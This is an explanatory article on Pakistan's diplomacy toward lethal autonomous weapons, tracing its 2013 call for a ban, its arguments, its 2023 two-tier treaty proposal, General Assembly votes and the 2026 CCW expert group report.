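# Pakistan's diplomacy for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

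## How did Pakistan come to call for a ban?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Pakistan has supported an international ban on them since 30 May 2013, the day states first debated them in an international forum. Most of the diplomacy since then has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. Pakistan initially wanted a complete ban before anyone fielded LAWS. Since 2023 it has proposed a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

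### The weapons and the treaty

States still dispute the exact definition of LAWS. The wording above follows Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing. He used the term "lethal autonomous robotics", which was usual at the time, and classified weapons by the human's role. An armed drone has a human "in the loop", a distant operator who decides to fire. A human "on the loop" watches the machine choose and can override it, though Heyns doubted that the override means much when the machine decides in nanoseconds. With a fully autonomous weapon, people set the goals and switch it on, and it then operates without further human involvement.

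The CCW has 128 member states and consists of a framework agreement with separate protocols for different weapons. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) points out that Protocols I and IV prohibit weapons outright, while the others regulate them. Protocol IV, the most relevant here, prohibits lasers designed to blind. States agreed to it before any army had deployed such a laser, which is why a speaker at the first CCW meeting on LAWS held it up as the example to follow (UN Geneva, 2014). CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block what most of the others want, a weakness that Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) stresses.

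A ban permanently forbids a weapon. A moratorium suspends work on it until states decide what to do, and regulation allows it under conditions. Each must also specify which activities it covers. Heyns listed those that states usually restrict: acquisition and stockpiling, research and development, testing, deployment, transfer, and use. China called for a ban in April 2018 but then clarified that it meant a ban only on use, which would leave China free to develop and produce the weapons.

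### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium, rather than a ban, on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. He also asked the UN's human rights chief to convene a panel of experts that would publish its findings within a year.

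Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, spoke twice. For the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 56 states, she asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough or whether states should start an international process towards a ban. Speaking for Pakistan alone, she said states needed to "move beyond national moratoria" and "should consider a ban on the use" of these weapons, with Protocol IV as the precedent. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) includes a transcript of her remarks made from UN video. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that had launched a month before Aftab spoke.

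Aftab argued that a war in which one side risks only money is one-sided killing, and that cheaper wars would be more frequent. She expected developing countries to be harmed most, as they had been by wars since the end of the Cold War. Her written text added that these countries "may not have access to this technology", but she left that phrase out when she spoke. The phrase suggests that Pakistan was worried about other countries having technology it lacked, as well as about the laws of war.

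Other states did not go this far. Sierra Leone endorsed Heyns's moratorium, and Cuba wanted one to hold until an international conference had set rules. The United Kingdom opposed both a moratorium and a ban. Its delegate said that existing law was sufficient, that his government had no plans to support a ban, and that the Council was the wrong place to discuss new weapons. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by the British disarmament group Article 36, described the UK as isolated even from the United States, France and Germany, although those allies had not endorsed a moratorium either. The US delegate pointed out that the Aegis and Patriot air defences had for decades been able to run autonomously under human supervision, and he wanted the discussion moved to a forum that included the states building such systems. Brazil and France suggested the CCW.

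Human Rights Watch describes Pakistan as the first state to call for a ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016) dates its call almost a year before the next ones, from Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See on 13 May 2014. These sources are not independent, since Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign, but the transcript confirms the date. In its summary of the debate, UN Geneva (2013) says that "several delegations" recommended a ban, but Pakistan is the only state that does so in its country-by-country account.

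It is unclear how much Pakistan asked for. Aftab spoke of the need to "consider" a ban, and only on "use". She also wanted restrictions at the earliest possible stage of development, so the limit to use may have been loose drafting. A news story, Business Recorder's *UN expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), quotes her as calling for "a complete ban", but the video transcript does not include the word "complete". Pakistan can accurately be called the first state to support a ban in an international forum, but its clear demand for a ban on development as well as use came later.

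### A firmer demand

Pakistan's language softened in the autumn of 2013. Zamir Akram, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke that October in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In the speech of 16 October, Pakistan said drones and autonomous robots should be "checked and brought under international regulation". On 29 October it called for states to curtail production under an international regime. The extracts from these statements in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) do not contain the word "ban".

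Pakistan's demand for a ban became firmer once states had a forum for discussing LAWS. On 15 November 2013, CCW members agreed to hold a first meeting on LAWS the following May, a decision the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) counted Pakistan among five states that explicitly called for a ban at that meeting. The same month, Pakistan told the Conference on Disarmament, Geneva's forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, that LAWS would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable" (UN Geneva, 2014). Its diplomats repeated those four adjectives for years.

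Akram used them again in the First Committee in October 2014, this time specifying that states must pre-emptively ban the "further development and use" of LAWS, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014). Six months later, at a CCW meeting of 88 countries, another Pakistani diplomat, Irfan Mahmood Bokhari, proposed a dedicated CCW protocol as the ban's legal form. Morley's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reports that only a small group at the meeting still wanted a ban. The head of the US delegation urged the meeting to concentrate on understanding the subject before choosing outcomes.

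In 2014, Akram also demanded that states already developing LAWS immediately stop producing and using them. Unlike Heyns, who had asked every state for a moratorium, Pakistan asked only the developers, so the burden would fall on the countries that were ahead. Pakistani delegates repeated the demand in 2016 and 2017 but limited it to production. Radio Pakistan reported it in 2018 under the headline *Pakistan calls for moratorium on production of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

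### The case against the weapons

Pakistan's diplomats used five main arguments, and the five do not all support the same kind of ban.

Pakistan told the First Committee in autumn 2016 that LAWS are unethical by nature because they leave decisions about life and death to machines (Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva, *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*). Heyns had called this an overriding consideration because, if it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it. He also gave the opposing view, that more precise machines might save lives and that rejecting them outright could fail to protect people. Pakistan did not address that objection in its speeches of 2016 and 2017.

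Pakistan's legal argument is easier to challenge. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. In 2016 Pakistan said that LAWS "will not be able to comply" with international law. A year later, in a speech published by its UN mission in Geneva, it said that they "cannot fully comply". Even the weaker claim goes further than Heyns, who thought that LAWS could foreseeably comply in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. The argument is also awkward for Pakistan because, if a weapon can never be used lawfully, existing law already forbids its use, which is close to the British case against a new treaty.

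Pakistan was also concerned about accountability. In October 2013 it said robots firing on pre-programmed targets would challenge the "affixation of responsibility", meaning it would be hard to say who was responsible for a wrongful death. Heyns feared that no adequate system of legal accountability could be devised.

The argument about the threshold for war applies even when a weapon hits the right target. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has less reason to hold back, and a very accurate weapon might tempt it more than an inaccurate one. Aftab made this point in 2013, and Pakistan repeated it in 2016 and 2017. It added that lethal autonomous weapons would set back arms control and disarmament.

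Pakistan's last argument was that the weapons would spread. In October 2013 it warned the states that had them that others would eventually get them too, and by 2016 it was warning that armed groups and terrorists could as well. This is the strongest of the five arguments for banning development and production as well as use, because a ban on use alone would leave weapons in state arsenals that armed groups could steal or copy.

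### The link with drone strikes

Pakistani diplomats nearly always raised LAWS together with armed drones. The United States had been striking suspected al-Qaeda and Taliban militants inside Pakistan since 2004, and in 2013 Business Recorder reported estimates of up to 3,587 people killed, as many as 884 of them civilians. Drones are not LAWS, because a person decides whether to fire. Heyns stressed that difference in a statement reprinted by Lawfare, as did the British delegate in the Council.

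Aftab nevertheless said the experience with drones showed that once states have developed such technologies and put them into operation, it is "almost impossible to restrict their use". Akram went further in October 2014, saying that strikes without the permission of the state concerned violated its sovereignty and the UN Charter, and that civilians had died in "signature strikes", which target unidentified people because of their pattern of behaviour. He added that reports of fully autonomous armed drones made the issue more urgent. He told the same committee that month that "technology must follow the law and not the other way around", Dawn reported.

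Officials gave drones as a reason to act early. It is reasonable to infer that the drone strikes caused Pakistan to adopt its position, given the timing and how often drones and autonomous weapons came up together. But neither Aftab nor Akram said so in these speeches, and Human Rights Watch does not mention drones in its account of Pakistan's position. Aftab could also have taken the lesson from Heyns, who had drawn a similar one in the report she was answering. Rivalry with India is another possible motive.

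In 2013 Dawn carried a report that Pakistan officially opposed US drone strikes and had joined Russia and China in requesting a UN investigation of drone warfare, but that observers believed it had tacitly approved some of the strikes.

Pakistan also sought different remedies for the two, a ban on LAWS and regulation of armed drones. In 2016 it objected to the use of armed drones "especially against civilians". By 2017 it objected to their "trans-border unauthorised use" outside international armed conflict, a phrase that does not cover a state's use of them on its own territory. Much of the complaint was about sovereignty and would apply equally to piloted aircraft.

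### The 2016 Review Conference

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years, and Pakistan presided over the fifth, in Geneva in December 2016. Reaching Critical Will (2016), a disarmament monitoring group, lists Ambassador Tehmina Janjua as President in its record of speakers at a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch, however, names Sri Lanka as CCW president for 2016, which conflicts with both this list and Pakistan's own account. The conference replaced the informal experts' meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, open to all CCW members.

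Pakistan deserves only part of the credit for this. The president of such a conference runs the meetings, consults delegations and can propose compromise texts, but under a consensus rule she cannot get a proposal adopted if even one state objects. British and German ambassadors led parts of the preparatory work. Slovakia and Slovenia, neither of which backed a ban, also supported formal talks that December. Pakistan later said only that it had presided and had "supported" the creation of the group.

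The result also fell well short of what Pakistan wanted, because the GGE could discuss LAWS but had no mandate to negotiate the protocol that Bokhari had called for. Only nine states supported a ban in March 2016, and nineteen did by the time the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017). Pakistan told the First Committee in 2017 that it would also accept talks in the Conference on Disarmament.

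The GGE first met in November 2017 under an Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) urged states outside the CCW to attend. In August 2019 Russia and the United States again rejected negotiations on a treaty as "premature", and either country alone could have stopped the talks under the consensus rule.

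## What would Pakistan's proposed treaty prohibit and regulate?

On 8 March 2023, with treaty negotiations still blocked, Pakistan gave the GGE an outline for a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate those that remain under human control. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's Dutch chair, explained in the group's *Chair's summary* (2024) that under this approach states must prohibit LAWS that are inherently incompatible with IHL and regulate those that could comply with it.

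Other countries proposed combining prohibitions with regulations before Pakistan did. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes a Chilean and Mexican text from August 2021 that took this approach. Eight other countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, submitted a full draft of a "Protocol VI" in July 2022. Pakistan did not sponsor either text.

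### The six prohibitions

Pakistan would prohibit the development, deployment and use, in all circumstances, of an autonomous weapon that:

- uses force without "human control over the decision to use force";
- cannot tell civilians, and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, from combatants, or indiscriminately targets civilian objects;
- causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury;
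- cannot take every feasible precaution during an attack to spare civilians and civilian objects;
- causes incidental civilian harm that exceeds the direct military advantage anticipated; or
- has effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain.

The clauses on distinction, unnecessary suffering, precautions and proportionality restate existing IHL, and some delegations told the GGE in August 2024 that existing law was sufficient. Pakistan disagrees, arguing that IHL depends on human agency, that no software, however sophisticated, can replace human judgement, and that one purpose of the CCW is to develop the law further.

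The restated rules would change existing law because they apply to the weapon itself. Today a commander who has checked that nobody else is in a stretch of sea may lawfully use a weapon there even if it cannot recognise civilians. Pakistan's wording would prohibit that weapon everywhere, starting at the development stage.

Proportionality is harder to turn into a test of a weapon. Civilian harm depends on where and when a commander attacks, so engineers cannot know during development whether a weapon "causes" too much. Under IHL, proportionality also depends on the harm an attacker could expect beforehand, whereas Pakistan's clause refers to the harm the weapon causes.

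The clause on predictability goes beyond existing IHL. Pakistan justifies it by citing biased data, machine-learning algorithms and the speed at which these weapons operate. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) reports that when the GGE discussed similar language in August 2024, the United States objected that IHL does not require predictability or explainability, and Russia proposed deleting the paragraph. Chile sides with Pakistan and would prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). In a debate on another part of the text, Pakistan told the same GGE meeting that states would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt their old conclusions. That is a reasonable defence of adding new law, but it does not establish how much predictability is adequate.

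The list of prohibited activities does not include production, stockpiling or transfer, although Pakistan had demanded since 2014 that developers stop production. A state that bought a finished weapon and stored it could argue that it had not developed, deployed or used it.

### Rules for weapons under human control

Weapons with human control over the decision to use force would have to meet seven further rules. Under two of them, a weapon must not be able to change its situation of use (the setting in which it operates) or its targeting parameters (what counts as a target) unless a human explicitly approves.

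The other five are requirements of design and use. The weapon must:

- target only objects that are military objectives by nature;
- have limits on the scope and scale of its use, including limits of time and area;
- identify and select potential targets in a transparent, "indubitable", reliable and predictable way;
- operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present; and
- allow a human to interrupt it at every stage.

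Pakistan's rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. They would not be allowed to target a school even if soldiers were fighting from it, because a school becomes a military objective only through such use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, recommends the same restriction. The ICRC (2026) also wants an explicit prohibition on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. Pakistan's rule only implies much the same prohibition, since a weapon limited to objects may not target people.

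The rule on civilians is the most restrictive. Read literally, it would make the weapon unlawful if there were a single farmhouse in the search area. That would rule out cities and most of the countryside in which armies fight, leaving little besides the open sea and empty desert. Chile's milder recommendation is that states should avoid using the weapons in urban or highly populated areas.

Pakistan offered no specific defence of this rule. Its supporters could reply that nobody has to trust a machine to weigh civilian harm where there are no civilians. That reply is coherent, but supporters who make it accept that the treaty would keep autonomous weapons off most battlefields, and armies that expect to fight near towns would have little reason to join.

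### What does "human control" mean?

Pakistan did not define "human control over the decision to use force", and the scope of the whole treaty depends on it.

On a strict reading of Pakistan's proposal, a person must approve each strike. Every weapon that fits the usual definition of LAWS would then be unlawful, and the seven rules would govern less autonomous weapons, such as a drone that finds targets and waits for permission to fire. Cuba has explicitly proposed prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Some of Pakistan's wording fits this reading. Pakistan said that any weapon whose critical functions (target selection and engagement) are outside human control violates IHL. It also wrote of weapons selecting "potential" targets, which suggests that a person makes the final choice.

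On a looser reading, a person exercises control by setting limits before launch on the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon then selects a target within those limits. This reading fits the paper better overall. Pakistan called for prohibitions and regulations on LAWS themselves, which implies that some LAWS would remain lawful. Limits on time and area would also matter much less if a person approved every strike.

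States disagree about whether the law requires human control. Australia told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that IHL does not expressly require it, while Brazil considered the requirement implicit in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity. At the GGE that August, delegations could not agree whether to put the word "human" before "control". A year later, they still disagreed about how to ensure human control, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025).

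Supporters of a treaty can answer the complaint that "meaningful human control" is vague by arguing that a treaty could set out concrete duties instead of defining the term. Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) describes the chair's draft as a good summary of the obligations needed to preserve such control. Pakistan's seven rules could serve as those duties, but its draft applies them only to weapons that already have human control, so a separate test is needed to identify those weapons.

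### An illustration: a munition that seeks radars

The following example does not come from Pakistan. A crew launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and crashes into its target. Before launch, the crew set a fixed search area and loaded a list of the signals that enemy air-defence radars emit. The munition circles for up to an hour and dives on the first radar whose signal matches the list. If it finds none, it ditches. Israel's Harpy, which *Laws on LAWS* lists among existing weapons with some autonomy, is a weapon of this general kind.

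In the second version, the munition's software can change the search area or the target list without asking the crew.

| Pakistan's rule | Fixed area and target list | Software can change the area or list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over the decision to use force | Fails if a person must approve each strike; complies if limits set before launch are enough | Fails on either reading |
| Distinction | Fails if the munition must recognise people; complies if it need only tell military radars from civilian ones | Same, with more room for error if the list grows |
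| No unnecessary suffering | Complies with an ordinary explosive warhead | Complies |
| Feasible precautions | Doubtful: the crew can check the area before launch, but the munition cannot check it during the attack | Fails once the munition leaves the area the crew checked |
| Proportionality | Depends on who is near the radar | The crew cannot estimate the harm in advance |
| Predictable effects | Probably complies: the crew knows the type of target, the area and the hour, though not which radar | Probably fails |
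| No change to the situation of use without approval | Complies | Fails if the area can change |
| No change to targeting parameters without approval | Complies | Fails if the list can change |
| Military objectives by nature only | Complies if the list contains only military radars | Fails if the software can add other objects |
| Limits of time and area | Complies | The hour still applies, but a changeable area is not a limit |
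| Transparent and reliable target selection | Depends on testing | Harder to demonstrate |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Complies over empty desert; fails near a village | Fails if a village is within reach |
| A human can interrupt it at every stage | Complies only with a working radio link until impact | Same |

On the looser reading, the fixed version could be lawful over empty desert if the crew can call off the attack. Jamming could cut the radio link, so the designers would probably have to make the munition abandon its attack whenever the link fails. The clauses on distinction and precautions remain a problem even over empty desert, because Pakistan applies them to the weapon's capabilities rather than the crew's actions. Taken literally, those clauses would prohibit a munition that meets all seven rules for regulated weapons.

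The munition remains open to debate even though the crew chooses the target list, because under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) a weapon can still be a LAWS when a human has set its target parameters. Sari (2026) argues that the operator and the system share target selection, and that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected. A crew that has specified only "air-defence radars" has therefore not finished verifying. This is a good argument for the strict reading, or at least for a small search area and a short flight.

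The second version is unlawful on either reading, but its designers could correct the main fault by making the munition send any proposed new area to the crew and wait for an answer. It would then comply with the rule on situations of use. Without that safeguard, it would break the rule even if it never left its original area in combat, because Pakistan's text concerns what the weapon can do.

### Verification and responsibility

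Verification is both important and difficult because inspectors could not see that ability from the outside. It depends on software, which a state could alter after an inspection.

In March 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries proposed that each state apply principles and good practices through its own system and share its experience voluntarily. Pakistan considers national measures, such as a government's legal reviews of its new weapons, useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them and standards would differ from country to country. It also does not want the GGE to legitimize them. It would keep voluntary transparency as a supplement to binding rules. *Killer algorithms need rules*, an opinion article in The News International, adds that national reviews and voluntary norms may preserve flexibility for technologically advanced states while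 excluding others from making the rules.

Pakistan calls compliance and verification provisions "key ingredients" but did not draft any. It suggested only that the treaty might need a technical annex, which states would negotiate after agreeing on the prohibitions and regulations. The 2022 draft Protocol VI did provide for annual meetings and annual reports on compliance, although self-reporting would not reveal hidden software either.

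Pakistan's proposed treaty would hold the humans responsible for a weapon, and in control of it, accountable for the consequences of its use. States would also have to create oversight and redress for suspected, reported or documented violations during development, deployment and use. Pakistan linked this to the general rules on state responsibility, under which a state that breaks its obligations must stop and make reparation. Those rules govern states but do not determine whether a commander, an operator or a programmer is to blame when a munition hits the wrong object, so the proposal only partly solves the problem Pakistan raised in 2013.

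### The security argument

Pakistan also wants the treaty to address wars that autonomous weapons might cause or worsen. It repeats its 2013 argument that wars are easier to start when fewer soldiers are at risk. It also warns that a state under attack may retaliate on another front and be tempted to ignore IHL to offset the attacker's advantage, which could turn a crisis into a spiral of reprisals. Pakistan adds that possessing LAWS could make pre-emptive strikes more attractive, and that states could use them for anonymous operations, including targeted killings in other countries.

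The argument is plausible, but Pakistan gave no evidence of how large the effect would be. Losing a machine instead of a pilot could also make it easier for a government not to retaliate. Much of the argument applies equally to missiles and remotely piloted drones.

Pakistan says the CCW must deal with these dangers because the convention's stated aims include ending the arms race and building confidence among states, as well as developing IHL. Yet Pakistan's proposed rules hardly address them. A munition that complied with every clause would still allow a government to attack without risking soldiers, and no clause limits how many such munitions a state may own. Pakistan left the security dangers to restraint in military doctrine, responsible behaviour and confidence-building between states, without specifying any of these.

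Later in 2023, Pakistan described a more modest role for the CCW. It told the First Committee that the CCW discussions "pivot on IHL" and that other aspects of military AI also needed attention. In another statement to the committee, it said it wanted other disarmament bodies to complement the CCW's work.

The 2023 paper ends by warning that, without a meaningful set of rules, states would be obliged to defend themselves "with the capabilities at their disposal" against their perceived adversaries. This wording leaves Pakistan free to build LAWS, though it does not say that Pakistan will. Moiz Khan, a researcher at a Pakistani air-power think tank, wants Pakistan to join a treaty only if its adversary does, and to research LAWS because a blanket ban is unlikely. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the Pakistani research institute ISSRA, calls the country's forceful position at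 the GGE perhaps "a bit premature".

### The 2024 paper

Pakistan submitted a second paper, "Elements of an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)", to the GGE's March 2024 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024). Saif ul Haq, an analyst at the Strategic Vision Institute in Islamabad, describes what appears to be the same paper in Defense Talks' *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*.

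He says Pakistan kept the two tiers and added a fuller definition. Under that definition, a weapon is a LAWS if its design and capability allow it to use lethal force without human intervention, regardless of how it is used or how destructive it is. A munition built to kill without human intervention would therefore count even if its owner used it only against unoccupied equipment.

Haq's account differs from the 2023 text in two other ways that affect the radar-seeking munition. He writes that the weapons should avoid densely populated centres, whereas the 2023 text excludes every place with civilians or civilian objects. If Haq is using Pakistan's own wording, Pakistan has removed the most restrictive rule in its draft, and the munition could operate over thinly populated farmland. He also writes that a LAWS must not be able to change its targeting parameters at any stage, without mentioning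 the 2023 exception for changes that a human approves. Both differences could come from his paraphrase, so they are weak evidence of a change in policy.

Pakistan's later papers concern military AI more broadly. One, which Pakistan cited in the First Committee in 2025, covers the roles of different UN forums.

### From a complete ban to two tiers

Pakistan moved gradually from calling for a complete ban to making its two-tier proposal. In 2021, between the two, it asked only that the coming CCW review conference establish a "robust" process on LAWS.

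If human control requires a person to approve each strike, the 2023 proposal would still make all LAWS unlawful and only clarifies Pakistan's earlier demand for a ban. If limits set before launch are enough, Pakistan has retreated from its 2016 position that LAWS would not be able to comply with international law, since regulating some LAWS makes sense only if those can comply. This would also weaken its moral argument that machines should not decide who dies, because radars have crews, and a munition that selects one radar among several may determine who is killed.

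The looser reading is more likely, so the proposal is best described as a retreat in scope. The retreat is smaller than the label "two-tier" suggests, because the 2023 rules would permit autonomous weapons in very few places.

The retreat also makes sense as a negotiating step, although Pakistan has not described it that way. Pakistan acknowledged in its paper that states had not agreed on the level of prohibitions and regulations, and a two-tier text had far more potential supporters than a complete ban. Automated Decision Research found that 47 of 58 submissions to the Secretary-General in 2024 favoured some form of prohibitions or regulations. China, for example, wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" systems and conclude a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones. Campaigners for a ban have also accepted the structure. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons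 Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

Pakistan is one of the 39 CCW members listed in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that these countries said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the chair's two-tier draft. Pakistan could hardly have joined them if it still insisted on a complete ban.

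## How has Pakistan voted and negotiated since 2023?

Since 2023 Pakistan has backed the UN General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS while asking states to negotiate a treaty in the CCW. These positions are compatible because none of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 opened treaty negotiations. The resolutions do not bind governments, but a majority can adopt them, so they show how much support a proposal has when no single state can block it.

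### The General Assembly votes

In autumn 2023, a group of countries introduced the first LAWS resolution. They wanted the Secretary-General to write a report that included the views of states and civil society. The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Pakistan voted for the draft and, in separate votes, for all four of its operative paragraphs (UN General Assembly, 2023). India abstained on each of those paragraphs but joined Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia in voting against the draft as a whole.

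Russia's delegate accused the sponsors of trying to move the subject out of the GGE. He opposed any binding instrument and argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. The US delegate voted for the resolution, but said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that her government did not support a parallel process.

The full Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). Pakistan again voted in favour. India was one of the four states that voted against (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

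A year later the Assembly went further and mandated consultations in New York open to every UN member, including the many that do not belong to the CCW. The First Committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Pakistan and the United States voted in favour and India abstained, according to the official roll call, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

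The General Assembly's 2025 resolution, 80/57, focused on the CCW, calling on its members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It did not mandate more consultations in New York, which disappointed campaigners. Austria and 30 co-sponsors put the draft forward, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Pakistan was not a co-sponsor. The First Committee approved the draft by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions.

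The United States had by then moved from support to opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists all thirteen states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the Assembly. Neither Pakistan nor India is among them, so each either voted in favour or did not vote. Pakistan almost certainly voted in favour, since five days earlier it had put its name to a paper calling for negotiations. India probably did too, since it had been active enough to explain its vote in the First Committee.

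| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Pakistan | India | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | For | Against | For |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | For | Abstained | For |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Probably for | Probably for | Against |

Delegates also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the totals but not each country's vote. The paragraph mentioning future negotiations had the least support in the Assembly, with 138 votes in favour, 5 against and 14 abstentions. Twenty fewer states voted on it than on the whole resolution, which accounts for much of the difference in support, but abstentions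 also doubled. Pakistan is not among the countries that explained their votes.

In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, escalate wars and spread to armed groups, worries that Pakistan has raised since 2013. The preamble also includes the point that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, which Pakistan's diplomats have tended to leave out.

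Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 supporters for 2026. This is presumably the First Committee count, because the full Assembly usually votes in December. Pakistan's record makes another vote in favour likely.

### Pakistan in the Geneva talks

In November 2023, CCW members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed the group to draft text that could end up in a treaty, but not to negotiate one. Pakistan went further in the First Committee that autumn, saying that discussions on LAWS should continue in the GGE and aim for a new protocol of prohibitions and regulations, according to the statement published by its UN mission in Geneva.

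Khalil Hashmi, as Pakistan's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, made the same demand more sharply, telling the First Committee that "a handful of states" were stalling progress and calling on them to drop their opposition to negotiating a binding instrument. *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*, a story from the state news agency APP, is dated 25 October but gives no year, so the speech may predate the 2023 proposal. The story does not quote him naming any of the states. Votes against the resolutions only roughly indicate which states he meant, since the United States voted in favour in 2023 while opposing negotiations.

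Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Pakistan as a speaker in the session on the work of the GGE, but not in the sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology or ethics. Its absence from the security session is surprising because Pakistan had complained that the CCW neglected security. Pakistan may have wanted to keep the debate centred on Geneva, but China, India and the United States also spoke only in the GGE session, so its choice is weak evidence of a strategy.

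Pakistan took a clearer position that September, when it joined a statement that Brazil delivered to the GGE for 42 states, three of them observers. In November it joined a fuller version, a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 42 CCW members, with Kiribati and Thailand joining as observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined since September, and Malawi had dropped out. Pakistan is the only South Asian country on either list, and Pakistan and France are the only nuclear-armed states.

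The paper concerns the rolling text, the draft elements of an instrument that the GGE chair had been revising since 2024. The 42 members acknowledged that the text was unfinished but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. They said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW" and to settle any remaining differences there. Pakistan thus accepted the chair's draft as the starting point, even though it had submitted two of its own.

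The paper had little immediate effect. CCW members skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported. They did set the dates for two GGE sessions and a review conference in 2026.

### What did the GGE agree in September 2026?

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, spent 2026 trying to make the rolling text acceptable to every member. He took delegations through it section by section in March, revised it in June and put it into a draft final report in July. In August he circulated compromise wording on the disputed paragraphs. He held no general debate at the session that opened on 31 August and told delegations that their positions were already well known, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

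The group then adopted its report by consensus. A United Nations transcript (2026) records In den Bosch later dating the decision to Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates it to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. AFP reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining LAWS and called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

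The report contains elements of an instrument and "other possible measures". Its main shortcoming for Pakistan is the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which the group carried over from its mandate. States could use the same elements for a binding protocol, as Pakistan wants, or for a non-binding political declaration.

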